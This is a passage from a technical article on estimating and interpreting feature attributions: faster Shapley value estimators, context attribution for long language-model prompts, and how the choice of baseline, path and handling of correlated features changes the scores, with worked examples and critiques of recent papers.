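φᵢ = c(aᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (τaⱼ + (1 − τ)bⱼ) dτ

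For debt this gives 8,000 × 0.5 × 0.625 = 2,500, as before. The product under the integral is a polynomial in τ, so a weighted sum over about half as many points as there are features gives the integral exactly. A leaf that depends on 30 features needs about 15 points, whereas the original formula sums over a billion sets. The original TreeSHAP algorithm uses a recursion through the tree instead, but relies on the same structure. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the software can treat each leaf separately and add up the results.

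Neural networks have no such product structure, so TreeSHAP doesn't work on them. TreeSHAP's scores are also exact only for its own definition of an absent feature, which is a separate choice.

### Newer estimators of Shapley values

For other models, recent work tries to get more accuracy out of each pass, for example by choosing better sets. For an image with 196 patches, drawing sets according to KernelSHAP's weights produces sets of one patch about 49 times as often as sets of 98. Leverage SHAP (2025) makes every set size equally likely. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it guarantees a fit nearly as good as the best linear function's with a number of draws a little more than proportional to d. This guarantee doesn't directly bound the error of any one score.

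Another improvement is to draw sets in pairs, each with its complement, the set of all features it leaves out. This helps because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs:

v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(complement of S)) / 2

Pairing a set with its complement cancels whatever their outputs have in common, while an estimator that draws them separately wastes effort on that shared part. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that for their type of estimator, pairing reduces the average squared error whenever the product of the two outputs is positive on average. This is always true if the output is a probability, but pairing may not help when outputs can have either sign.

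PolySHAP instead adds terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's linear model, fits the expanded model, and divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. The two-feature game is exactly 2z₁ + 4z₂ + 4z₁z₂, where z is 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. Splitting the last coefficient gives the first feature 2 + 2 = 4 and the second 4 + 2 = 6. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, every added group of terms made the estimates more accurate for the same number of passes.

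However, the fit needs more passes than it has terms. With 196 patches there are 19,110 pairs, so a model with a term for every patch and pair would need more than 19,306 passes. Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that KernelSHAP with paired draws returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs, without fitting any pair terms. PolySHAP improves on paired KernelSHAP only when it includes groups of three or more. For most users, switching on paired draws is the improvement that takes the least computation.

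All of these methods fix their rule for drawing sets in advance and treat sets of the same size alike. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each set based on earlier results. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for every set and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the set whose output should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This should help especially when a few features account for most of the interactions, since the method can concentrate on them.

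On 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features or other scored items, ShaplEIG was almost always at least as accurate as its competitors with budgets of up to 512 evaluations. But choosing the sets takes a lot of computing, and a single run with 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours.

ShapleyOG removes most of that overhead. It models only v_odd, which halves the data, and it refits the Gaussian process only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. In tests on 15 tasks, it cut the overhead by a factor of 233 to 1,634. On one table with 101 features, the overhead fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. ShapleyOG's error averaged 1.03 times that of ShaplEIG, ranging from 0.53 to 1.48 times across tasks.

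Whether adaptive draws are worthwhile depends on how long one evaluation takes. When it took a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every non-adaptive method given the same total time. When it took a hundredth of a second, ShapleyOG's own computations took up most of the time, and a simpler method called OddSHAP was faster. Non-adaptive methods also did better on some tasks with 20 or fewer features. Paired draws are therefore a better choice for a small image classifier that processes hundreds of altered images per second, while a large language model with a long prompt is a good candidate for adaptive draws.

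Adalina addresses memory as well as accuracy. Some earlier estimators with good guarantees store a table whose size grows with the square of the number of features. For 196 patches that is only 38,416 numbers, but for the 50,176 pixels of the same image it is 2.5 billion. Adalina's memory grows only in proportion to the number of features, n. To keep the error of the whole list of scores below ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of passes proportional to

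(n / ε²) · log(1/δ)

Here the error is the square root of the sum of all scores' squared errors. Adalina also subtracts an adjustable function whose Shapley values are all zero. This leaves the answer unchanged but reduces the variation between draws, and Li and colleagues prove that it lowers the average squared error. The number of passes still grows as 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many passes.

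### Long prompts

Context attribution is the task of identifying which parts of a prompt led a language model to a given response. The standard score, leave-one-out, is the change in the response's log-probability when one part is removed, with the response held fixed. Scoring every token in a 10,000-token prompt this way takes 10,000 extra model calls, each of which processes almost the whole prompt again.

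Some shortcuts reduce the computation. Software can reuse stored results for the part of the prompt before the deletion, or use a smaller model as a stand-in. It can also score passages first and then score word pieces only within the best passages. If the prompt has 100 passages of 100 word pieces each, scoring all the passages and then the word pieces of one passage takes 200 calls. But this misses any important word in a passage that got a low score. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out that such heuristics have no accuracy guarantees for modern models, and propose a method that has one.

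Their method replaces deletion with a dial. Each word piece i gets a number wᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), and every attention head in every layer multiplies that word piece's weight by 1 − wᵢ before averaging. The measured output becomes a smooth function φ(w), which near the full prompt looks like

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The first sum holds the effects of single word pieces and comes from an ordinary gradient. The later sums hold curvature and joint effects, which are far too numerous to compute because 10,000 word pieces have 100 million coefficients bᵢⱼ. But the leave-one-out score of word piece i needs only the terms in which i appears alone, such as bᵢᵢ.

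The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute φ(0) and its gradient at the full prompt.
2. Draw a random direction and differentiate the gradient along it. For every word piece at once, this gives a noisy estimate of the missing terms that is correct on average.
3. Repeat with new directions and average the estimates, leaving out the most extreme ones.
4. Find the word pieces whose estimates are likely to be worst, and measure those by actual deletion.

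For an error of about ε with a fixed probability of success, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, or to n, the number of word pieces in the prompt, if that is smaller. For ε = 0.01, the first expression is about 215, before an unknown constant factor, whether the prompt has 10,000 word pieces or a million. Directly adapting an earlier algorithm for training data attribution would require a number of calls proportional to log(n) / ε², which is about 92,000 for the same ε and 10,000 word pieces, before its own constant factor.

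All of this depends on an assumption called stability, which limits the size of the coefficients of each degree r. The square root of the sum of their squares must be at most α(B) / Bʳ for every positive B, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, for instance, the limit falls by a factor of four with each degree, so high-degree joint effects have to be small.

The assumption also limits how many word pieces can matter. If 10,000 word pieces each had a linear effect of 0.1, the square root of the summed squares would be 10, and it would grow with the length of the prompt. A fixed limit on this total rules that out. Only about 1/ε word pieces can then have large errors, few enough for step 4 to measure directly, so the count does not depend on the prompt's length.

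Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. No algorithm that learns about φ only through its values, gradients and derivatives along chosen directions can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions of the form wᵀAw, where A is a random symmetric matrix. The leave-one-out scores are the diagonal entries of A, and each call reveals only A multiplied by one or two vectors. After too few calls, many diagonal entries are still partly random, and the largest error among them exceeds ε. The bound concerns the worst case, so an algorithm that exploits other properties of language models could need fewer calls.

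The experiment covers much less than the theory. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short passages and a question about the colour that a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer, and deleting it lowered the log-probability of the response the most. The team measured that passage's score exactly, kept the passage in the prompt and estimated the scores of the other eleven. Over 128 trials with eight random directions each, the estimates varied less than those from the adapted earlier algorithm. The coefficients also shrank from degree one to degree four, as expected under stability.

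With 12 passages, deleting each in turn would probably have been faster, as Liaw and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, one prompt of fixed length can't show whether α stays constant as prompts get longer, which is the part of the assumption that makes the number of calls independent of length. I expect that part to fail for some tasks, such as averaging a thousand numbers or judging the overall tone of a long conversation, where many word pieces may each matter a little.

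HETA takes a different route and accepts a higher cost per word piece. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, compute

score(i) = Mᵢ · (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

Mᵢ measures how much information flows from word piece i to the predicted one through the attention layers. Sᵢ estimates curvature from second derivatives, which can detect an influence where the gradient is zero. Iᵢ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the software masks word piece i. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5. A version that needs less computation approximates the second derivatives and processes the prompt in overlapping windows of 512 word pieces.

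The table gives the reported running times and peak memory on one 80 GB A100 GPU. The first three rows are for 1,000 texts and the last is for 500.

| Model | Word pieces per text | Full HETA | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1,024 | 310 s, 24.0 GB | 180 s, 16.1 GB |
| GPT-J 6B | 1,024 | 455 s, 53.2 GB | 245 s, 31.7 GB |
| Phi-3 14B | 1,024 | 520 s, 47.0 GB | 275 s, 30.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 2,048 | 1,180 s, 74.5 GB | 620 s, 49.7 GB |

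Doubling the length to 2,048 word pieces nearly tripled the time for GPT-J, to between 1,230 and 1,280 seconds. The version that uses less compute did only slightly worse on the quality measures. On GPT-J, for example, a faithfulness score based on deleting words fell from 0.61 to 0.58.

The absolute times are hard to believe. Pramanik and colleagues also report 455 seconds for GPT-J with texts of only 512 word pieces, so one of the two lengths is probably wrong. The formula also requires a separate masked run for every word piece, about 1,000 per text. One run of a model with 6 billion parameters over 1,024 word pieces takes about 12 trillion arithmetic operations. Even at the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion per second, the masked runs alone would take about 40 seconds per text, while the reported time is about half a second. The comparison between the full and the less compute-intensive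 version may still be informative, but the times themselves are too unreliable for planning a compute budget.

### Memory, and models without gradients

More passes take more time but not necessarily more memory. The steps of Integrated Gradients and the noisy input copies in SmoothGrad are independent, so software can run them one after another and keep only a running total. Running them in parallel is faster but needs memory for all of them at once.

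Backward passes are the larger problem, because the intermediate results they need grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues' method needs still more memory, because it carries several degrees of derivatives through the whole network at once. Each call they count therefore takes more time and memory than a forward pass. KernelSHAP's regressions are small by comparison. The table for 196 patches has 2,440 rows and 196 columns and takes about 4 MB. But a PolySHAP fit with all pairs and 20,000 draws would need about 3 GB.

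Many of the strongest language models are available only through an interface without gradients, which rules out Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, HETA and the method of Liaw and colleagues. The methods in this section that work on any model can still be used, but each pass is a paid call. KernelSHAP's default for 196 passages is 2,440 calls. If the prompt has 10,000 word pieces and an average call keeps half of them, one explanation sends about 12 million word pieces through the model. Such calls usually take longer than a tenth of a second, the point at which ShapleyOG starts to be worthwhile.

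These methods also need a number to explain. The natural choice is the log-probability of a fixed response, but some interfaces don't provide it. Users of those interfaces have to generate new responses to each altered prompt and score their similarity to the original response. If the model samples randomly, the same prompt can produce different responses, so each altered prompt may need several calls for a stable score.

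## What is the input compared with, and how far does the choice change the scores?

In the loan example, the applicant's offer of 20,000 euros was 8,000 above the baseline. If the baseline were instead an applicant who would get 18,000, the scores would have to add up to only 2,000, and a different feature might have the highest score. A score therefore means little unless the user knows the baseline.

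### Which methods need a baseline or background data

The table groups the main methods by how they represent an absent feature. The expected gradients method averages Integrated Gradients scores over many baselines.

| Requirement | Methods |
|---|---|
| Neither | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LRP |
| A baseline of zero, built in | Gradient times input |
| One baseline | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, LIME for images |
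| Background data | Expected gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME for tables, feature permutation |
| Counts of training samples, stored in the trees | TreeSHAP |

Users of gradient times input accept a baseline of zero without choosing it, and so do users of LRP's simple rule in ReLU networks.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. Many differ mainly in what they put in a feature's place. Occlusion fills in zeros, while LIME uses default values for images and random replacement values for tabular data. A few methods need no replacement values because they train a separate model without the feature. This is feasible for a small table, but the resulting scores describe what a type of model can learn from the remaining features, not how one trained model uses them.

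### One function, two baselines

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, which outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), shows how much the baseline matters. Its gradient is x₂ for x₁ and x₁ for x₂. Integrated Gradients averages each gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by that feature's change from the baseline.

From the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α):

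φ₁ = (1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2

φ₂ = (1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2

From the baseline (1, 0), it runs through the points (1, α):

φ₁ = (1 − 1) · ∫₀¹ α dα = 0

φ₂ = (1 − 0) · ∫₀¹ 1 dα = 1

The output is 0 at both baselines, so both attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. They differ because each measures the change from a different baseline. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job (x₁) and a guarantor (x₂). If we compare an approved applicant with someone who has neither, the job and the guarantor share the credit equally, but if we compare them with someone who has only a job, the guarantor gets all the credit. Shapley values with the same two baselines are also (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), so the difference is not specific to Integrated Gradients.

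With the baseline (1, 0), the job gets a score of zero even though the bank would reject the applicant without it. The same thing happens in real models. *Beyond Attention* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a transformer for microbiome data, in which each input vector combines a bacterial species with its abundance. The baseline sets the abundance to zero but keeps the species, so the species gets a score of zero by construction. As the paper points out, this doesn't mean that the model ignores the species.

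In language models, the baseline also determines whether words the model has already generated can receive credit. A model that translates "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est" before "noir", and it uses those three words as input when it predicts the fourth. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested two baselines on 120 questions, which the language model OLMoE-1B-7B answered in up to 16 word pieces each. With a baseline of all zeros, the generated words received 29% of the total absolute score and the question received 25%. The second baseline kept the generated words at their real values, so they scored zero and only the prompt could receive credit.

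Changing the baseline also changed the ranking of the prompt's word pieces. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompt scores was 0.63, and on average 56% of the five highest-scoring word pieces were the same. For comparison, explaining a word's log-probability instead of its raw score gave a correlation of 0.57. Someone who wants to know which passage of a document led to an error in a summary needs the baseline that keeps the generated words. With an all-zero baseline, the summary's earlier words may receive most of the attribution, which could wrongly suggest that the document played no part.

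*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a related risk, that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline. The example is a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-variable model of convection. Repeating Integrated Gradients with another baseline changed which variables appeared to matter, and the paper treats both results as correct.

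### Common baselines and their faults

No common baseline represents "absent" perfectly.

| Input | Baseline | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Black | Black pixels always score zero |
| Image | Average colour or grey | Pixels of that colour score zero, and large grey areas look unnatural |
| Image | Blurred copy | Large shapes and colours remain, so they get too little credit |
| Image | Random noise | The model may react to the noise, and scores vary between draws |
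| Image | Other images | Their patches may contain evidence for or against the label |
| Text | Vector of zeros | Most models never see it in training |
| Text | Padding token | Models normally see it only outside the text |
| Text | Mask token | It means "absent" only to models that trained with it |
| Text | Deletion | The remaining words move and may no longer make sense |
| Table | Zero | It may be impossible or extreme, such as an income of 0 |
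| Table | Average | Average values score zero, and nobody has 1.8 children |
| Table | Other rows | Mixing rows can create impossible combinations |

Integrated Gradients includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero for a black pixel when the baseline is black. If a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, the feathers therefore get no credit. A white baseline would fix this, but a swan's white feathers would then get no credit. Occlusion has the same problem when it covers black pixels with a black square.

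*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good baseline for images should remove information and still leave an image that the model can process normally. None of the baselines it tested did both. Those that removed more information produced stranger images, and filling the gaps with an image-generating model didn't solve the problem. Even when an image consisted only of the baseline, the model usually predicted some label with confidence. The paper therefore proposes computing a separate baseline image for each model, one that produces zeros in the network's second-to-last layer.

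For text, the main disagreement is about using the mask token as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked positions and so learns in training that a mask means a position holds no information. The paper notes that most language models, which predict the next word piece, have no comparable token. This argument supports the choice of baseline, but it supports the path from baseline to input less well, because Integrated Gradients also runs the model on blends of mask and word piece, while in training each position contains one or the other.

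*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends mask tokens for language models more generally, on the grounds that they remove a word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs. That claim is too broad, since Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, report that masking makes models that predict the next word piece produce degenerate outputs, and they therefore use other replacements for those models.

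When a table is written out as text and a method masks the "5" in "Age: 50", the model may read an age of 0 and react to that strange value. *TabSHAP* (2026) avoids this by treating each field, with its name and value, as one feature and removing it as a whole.

### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients replaces the single baseline with background data and averages the results:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) ]

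Each draw takes a random baseline x′ from the background data and a random α between 0 and 1, which sets a point on the line from x′ to x. A draw needs one forward and one backward pass, so the method doesn't have to run Integrated Gradients in full for every baseline. A black pixel can now get credit because most of the other images aren't black there.

For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), suppose the background data consist of four samples:

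| Baseline | Output at baseline | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The average scores add up to 3/4, the difference between the output (1) and the average output over the background data (1/4). Completeness therefore still holds, but relative to that average. Averaging also loses information. With only (1, 0) and (0, 1) as background data, the scores would be (1/2, 1/2), the same as for the single baseline (0, 0), although neither background point gives an even split on its own.

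The method may need many draws. *XU-RS* (2026), which studies the uncertainty of language models on multiple-choice questions, used 256 reference prompts and 512 draws per attribution for SmolLM3. For a Llama model, it averaged three runs, each with 1,024 reference prompts and 1,024 draws. The three runs together required 3,072 forward and backward passes for one attribution, about 60 times as many as Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

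*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a text model by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring the change in the output. GradientSHAP, Captum's version of expected gradients, did worse than Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. But GradientSHAP ran with default settings and took only a tenth of the time, so too few draws could explain its poor result, and the comparison doesn't show that averaging over baselines is a bad idea.

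Users still have to choose the background data. Comparing a rejected applicant with approved applicants shows what they had that he lacked, while comparing him with all applicants answers a broader question. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed the background data ten times for methods that explain time series, and KernelSHAP's scores varied the most. This ranking is weak evidence because the test used only one sample from each of four datasets and the paper's own method performed well. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) varied the size of the background data and how it was sampled. It warns that small changes in the scores can change which features rank highest, and those are often the only features users look at.

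*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the absence of evidence by a prediction that gives every label the same probability, rather than by a chosen baseline input. The method starts from the real image, changes it in small steps that bring the prediction closer to this reference, and adds up the gradients along the way. This removes the choice between a black and a grey baseline, but each image leads to a different end point, so the scores for two images are measured against different end points. Equal probabilities can also result from conflicting evidence rather than a lack of evidence. In tests on six image classifiers, FRInGe's clearest improvement was on one measure of quality, and it was merely competitive on the others.

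### The path from the baseline to the input

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, but a method can follow any path γ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

Here γᵢ′(α) is how fast feature i changes at that point on the path. For a smooth function, the scores satisfy completeness on every path, but they can differ from path to path. In the example f = x₁ · x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), suppose the path first raises x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raises x₂ from 0 to 1. While x₁ rises, x₂ is 0, so the output doesn't change and x₁ gets no credit. The output then rises to 1 as x₂ rises, so x₂ gets all the credit. Raising x₂ first gives all the credit to x₁ instead, and the straight line splits the credit evenly.

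*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites a game-theoretic result that only path methods satisfy three conditions that Shapley values also satisfy: completeness, a score of zero for features that never matter, and additivity over sums of functions. These conditions don't determine which path to use. The argument for the straight line is that it treats interchangeable features alike, a property called symmetry.

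Other paths are designed to avoid noisy gradients. Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features with small gradients first, which steers the path around places where the output changes sharply. Blur Integrated Gradients goes from a heavily blurred version of the image to the sharp original, so large shapes appear before fine details. The blurred image is the baseline, so choosing this path also determines the baseline.

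Zhang and colleagues' method, SAMP, searches for the path that concentrates the credit on the fewest features. It ranks scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 above 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At each step it switches on the pixels expected to change the output most. The resulting pictures are easier to read, but concentration is not evidence that the scores are right. For x₁ · x₂, this criterion ranks scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1) above (1/2, 1/2), although the two features are interchangeable.

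Changing the baseline can matter as much as changing the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three path methods with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 classifier. Its own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients, adds coarse structure before fine detail. The table gives the results on DiffID, which measures how well the scores identify the pixels that matter to the model. A higher DiffID is better.

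| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With the black baseline, the straight path scores much worse than the other two. With the blurred baseline, it beats the guided path and comes close to the spectral one. With the average-colour baseline, the guided path scores best. Testing only the black baseline would therefore overstate the benefit of changing the path, because ordinary Integrated Gradients, which uses the straight path, can get most of the same improvement from a better baseline.

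Another problem for text is that the straight line passes through blends of word vectors that match no real word. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. This requires a separate run for each word, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took about ten times as long as the ordinary method and improved the results on only one measure, for texts of up to ten word pieces.

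A path can also cross sudden jumps inside the model. Mixture-of-experts models, such as OLMoE, send each word piece through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. The choice of experts can switch along the path, changing the output in a way that the gradient does not capture. On 60 questions, Nguyen found a median completeness gap of 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably close it. Keeping the experts that the model chose for the real input reduced the gap to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. But the scores then leave out the effect of switching experts, which is part of how the model responds to its input.

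### Correlated features

To compute v(S), Shapley methods need a rule for filling in the absent features. The marginal value function takes their values from background data without regard to the present features:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_absent) ]

The conditional value function uses only values that fit the present features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here X is a random sample from the data, and x_S is the actual values of the features in S. Sarpong and Commey also list a version with a single baseline, v(S) = f(x_S, x′_absent). They explain that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

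To see the difference, suppose two yes-or-no features always have the same value, which is 1 in half of the samples. The model is f = x₁, so it never uses x₂. At the input (1, 1), the three rules give these results:

| Rule | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

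The conditional rule gives half the credit to x₂, which the model ignores, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued for the marginal rule in a 2020 paper on feature relevance as a causal problem. They reasoned that giving the model a value is an intervention on its input, and the model's response to that value doesn't depend on how features are correlated in the world. Changing x₂ never changes the output, so its score should be zero.

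Kjersti Aas and colleagues argued for the conditional rule in 2021. The marginal rule runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur, and the model's output there may be arbitrary. For example, a second model, g = 11x₁ − 10x₂, gives the same output as f on every real sample because the two features are always equal. Its marginal scores are 5.5 and −5, while its conditional scores are still 0.25 and 0.25. Covert and colleagues also favour the conditional rule, arguing that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability.

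The choice depends on whether the user is asking about the model as a function or about its predictions on realistic data. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses an applicant's nationality needs the marginal rule, because the conditional rule could give nationality a score just because it is correlated with income. Someone asking what information the predictions reflect would want that correlation to count. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work concluding that neither rule is correct for every purpose.

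The conditional rule is harder to apply because each set of present features needs its own conditional distribution, and errors in estimating these distributions directly affect the scores. The marginal rule, which is KernelSHAP's default, needs only background data.

Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi pointed out that several quantities are called "Shapley values". Martino and Tschiatschek summarise that work as linking these versions to different choices of reference. Covert and colleagues list at least six ways of removing features among methods that compute Shapley values for a prediction, including separate models, uniform random values and TreeSHAP's tree-based rule.

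### Excluding impossible combinations

RelShap keeps most of the marginal rule but excludes combinations that break known rules in the data. Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, illustrate it with a rejected loan applicant who is 35 years old. The model's inputs include both age and life stage, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. To compute v(S) when only age is present, KernelSHAP may take the other values from a 63-year-old applicant:

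| Version | Age | Life stage | Employment | Total of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicant | 35 | Middle | Self-employed | 119 |
| KernelSHAP | 35 | Older | Unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap with the age rule | 35 | Middle | Unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap with the original records | 35 | Middle | Self-employed | 119 |

KernelSHAP gave life stage a score of +0.23, the highest of any feature. Excluding the impossible combinations reduced that score to 0 and moved age to first place. Random draws did not cause the difference, because Lee and colleagues used every set of features and every background sample. Life stage adds no information when age is present, but it could still get some credit when age is absent, and Lee and colleagues note that its score won't always be exactly zero.

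Another test used an artificial model with a known answer. On possible inputs, the model returned 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. On impossible combinations of age and life stage, it added a number that depended on life stage. KernelSHAP produced impossible combinations for 31.8% of feature sets, compared with 4.8% for a conditional version of SHAP and 5.1% for ManifoldShap, which tries to stay close to the real data. RelShap produced none and was the only method that always ranked age first.

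This test favours RelShap by design, because the model misbehaves exactly on the inputs that RelShap's rules exclude. KernelSHAP correctly shows that the function depends on life stage. RelShap gives the better answer only for a user who cares about applicants who could exist. The marginal and conditional rules differ on the same point. Impossible inputs are common, though. On real and synthetic datasets without extra constraints on the allowed values, 64% to 74% of the feature sets broke at least one dependency.

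RelShap can also learn false rules. It searches the data for columns that determine other columns, and in a small table a column can appear to do so by chance. In the published excerpt of six applicants, everyone has a different transaction total, so the total appears to determine age. Lee and colleagues rely on users to check the rules. Using the original records also makes a feature's credit depend partly on who else is in the database. If only one applicant is 35, knowing the age fixes every other feature, so age alone gives the full output.

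### Experiments that change the baseline

For images, the effect of the baseline depends on the model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) varied the baseline for its own version of Integrated Gradients on two classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101. Single-colour baselines gave similar results, with measures of how well the scores located the object staying within 8.4% of their average. Other baselines had very different effects on the overlap between the highlighted area and the object:

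| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 31% lower | Best result of all baselines |
| Normally distributed noise | About 75% lower | Almost unchanged |
| Replacements that destroy the image's structure | 56% to 80% lower | At most 15% lower |

A baseline that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another. Even when the baselines were all single colours, drawing a random colour for each image made the scores on ResNet101 about a hundred times less stable.

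The baseline also affects the tests for comparing attribution methods. A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the output falls, so it needs replacement values too. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, and the methods' ranking changed with the replacement values.

A deletion test can favour an attribution method just because both represent an absent feature in the same way, and this has been proved even for linear models. Take f = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (10, 1). Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by 10 for x₁ and by 3 for x₂, which matches the ranking by gradient times input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature changes the output by 0.5 for x₁ and by 1.5 for x₂ on average, which matches the ranking by the plain gradient.

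Insertion tests, which start from the baseline and add the highest-scoring pixels first, gave more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the model was trained on, so stable rankings don't make the test reliable.

Aghababaei and colleagues compared zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average word vector as baselines for Integrated Gradients on text. Their model was BERTAgent, a version of the RoBERTa transformer that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. They used about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets, took 300 steps per attribution, and measured how the output changed when they removed either the highest-scoring words or all the others. The differences between baselines were small, but mask tokens consistently did worst. They recommend zeros, partly because the model's output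 at that baseline was closest to zero.

This is surprising because RoBERTa trained with mask tokens. A possible reason is that its training masked only a few words per text, whereas this baseline masks every word. Diffusion language models also train on heavily masked texts, so mask tokens may still be a suitable baseline for them. The result also doesn't show that zeros work well for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example where Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gave too much credit to the beginning of a prompt and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The paper concludes that the method performs poorly on such models, but one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

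Basu and Chakraborty varied the replacement in tests of explanations for seven language models on four tasks. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of word pieces and either deleted the rest or replaced them with word pieces from other texts. They measured how often the kept word pieces preserved the prediction better than a random selection of the same size. Random scores would achieve 50%. The table shows some of the results, including the largest gap. The inference task asks whether one sentence follows from another.

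| Model and scores | Task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, attention weights | Inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, gradient | Inference | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, attention weights | Film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, attention weights | Inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on inference, attention weights look slightly better than the gradient with deletion but do worse than random scores with replacement, while the gradient hardly changes. Such reversals were not typical. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights on 28 combinations of model and task, and in 23 of them deletion and replacement gave results on the same side of their 55% threshold for positive evidence. On short texts, the median gap between the two results was 1.7 percentage points. Since nobody can tell in advance which combinations will reverse, Basu and Chakraborty recommend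 running both versions and treating a large gap as a measure of how uncertain the verdict is.

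## Can the scores show features that act together or cancel out?

The bank from the previous section approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job and a guarantor. A second bank requires at least one of the two. An applicant who has both gets the loan from either bank, and compared with an applicant who has neither, the job and the guarantor each have a Shapley value of 1/2 at both banks. But if the applicant lost the job, the first bank would refuse the loan and the second would still grant it.

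The first bank's rule is the logical function AND, and the second's is OR. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the interaction term separates the two rules:

interaction = v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

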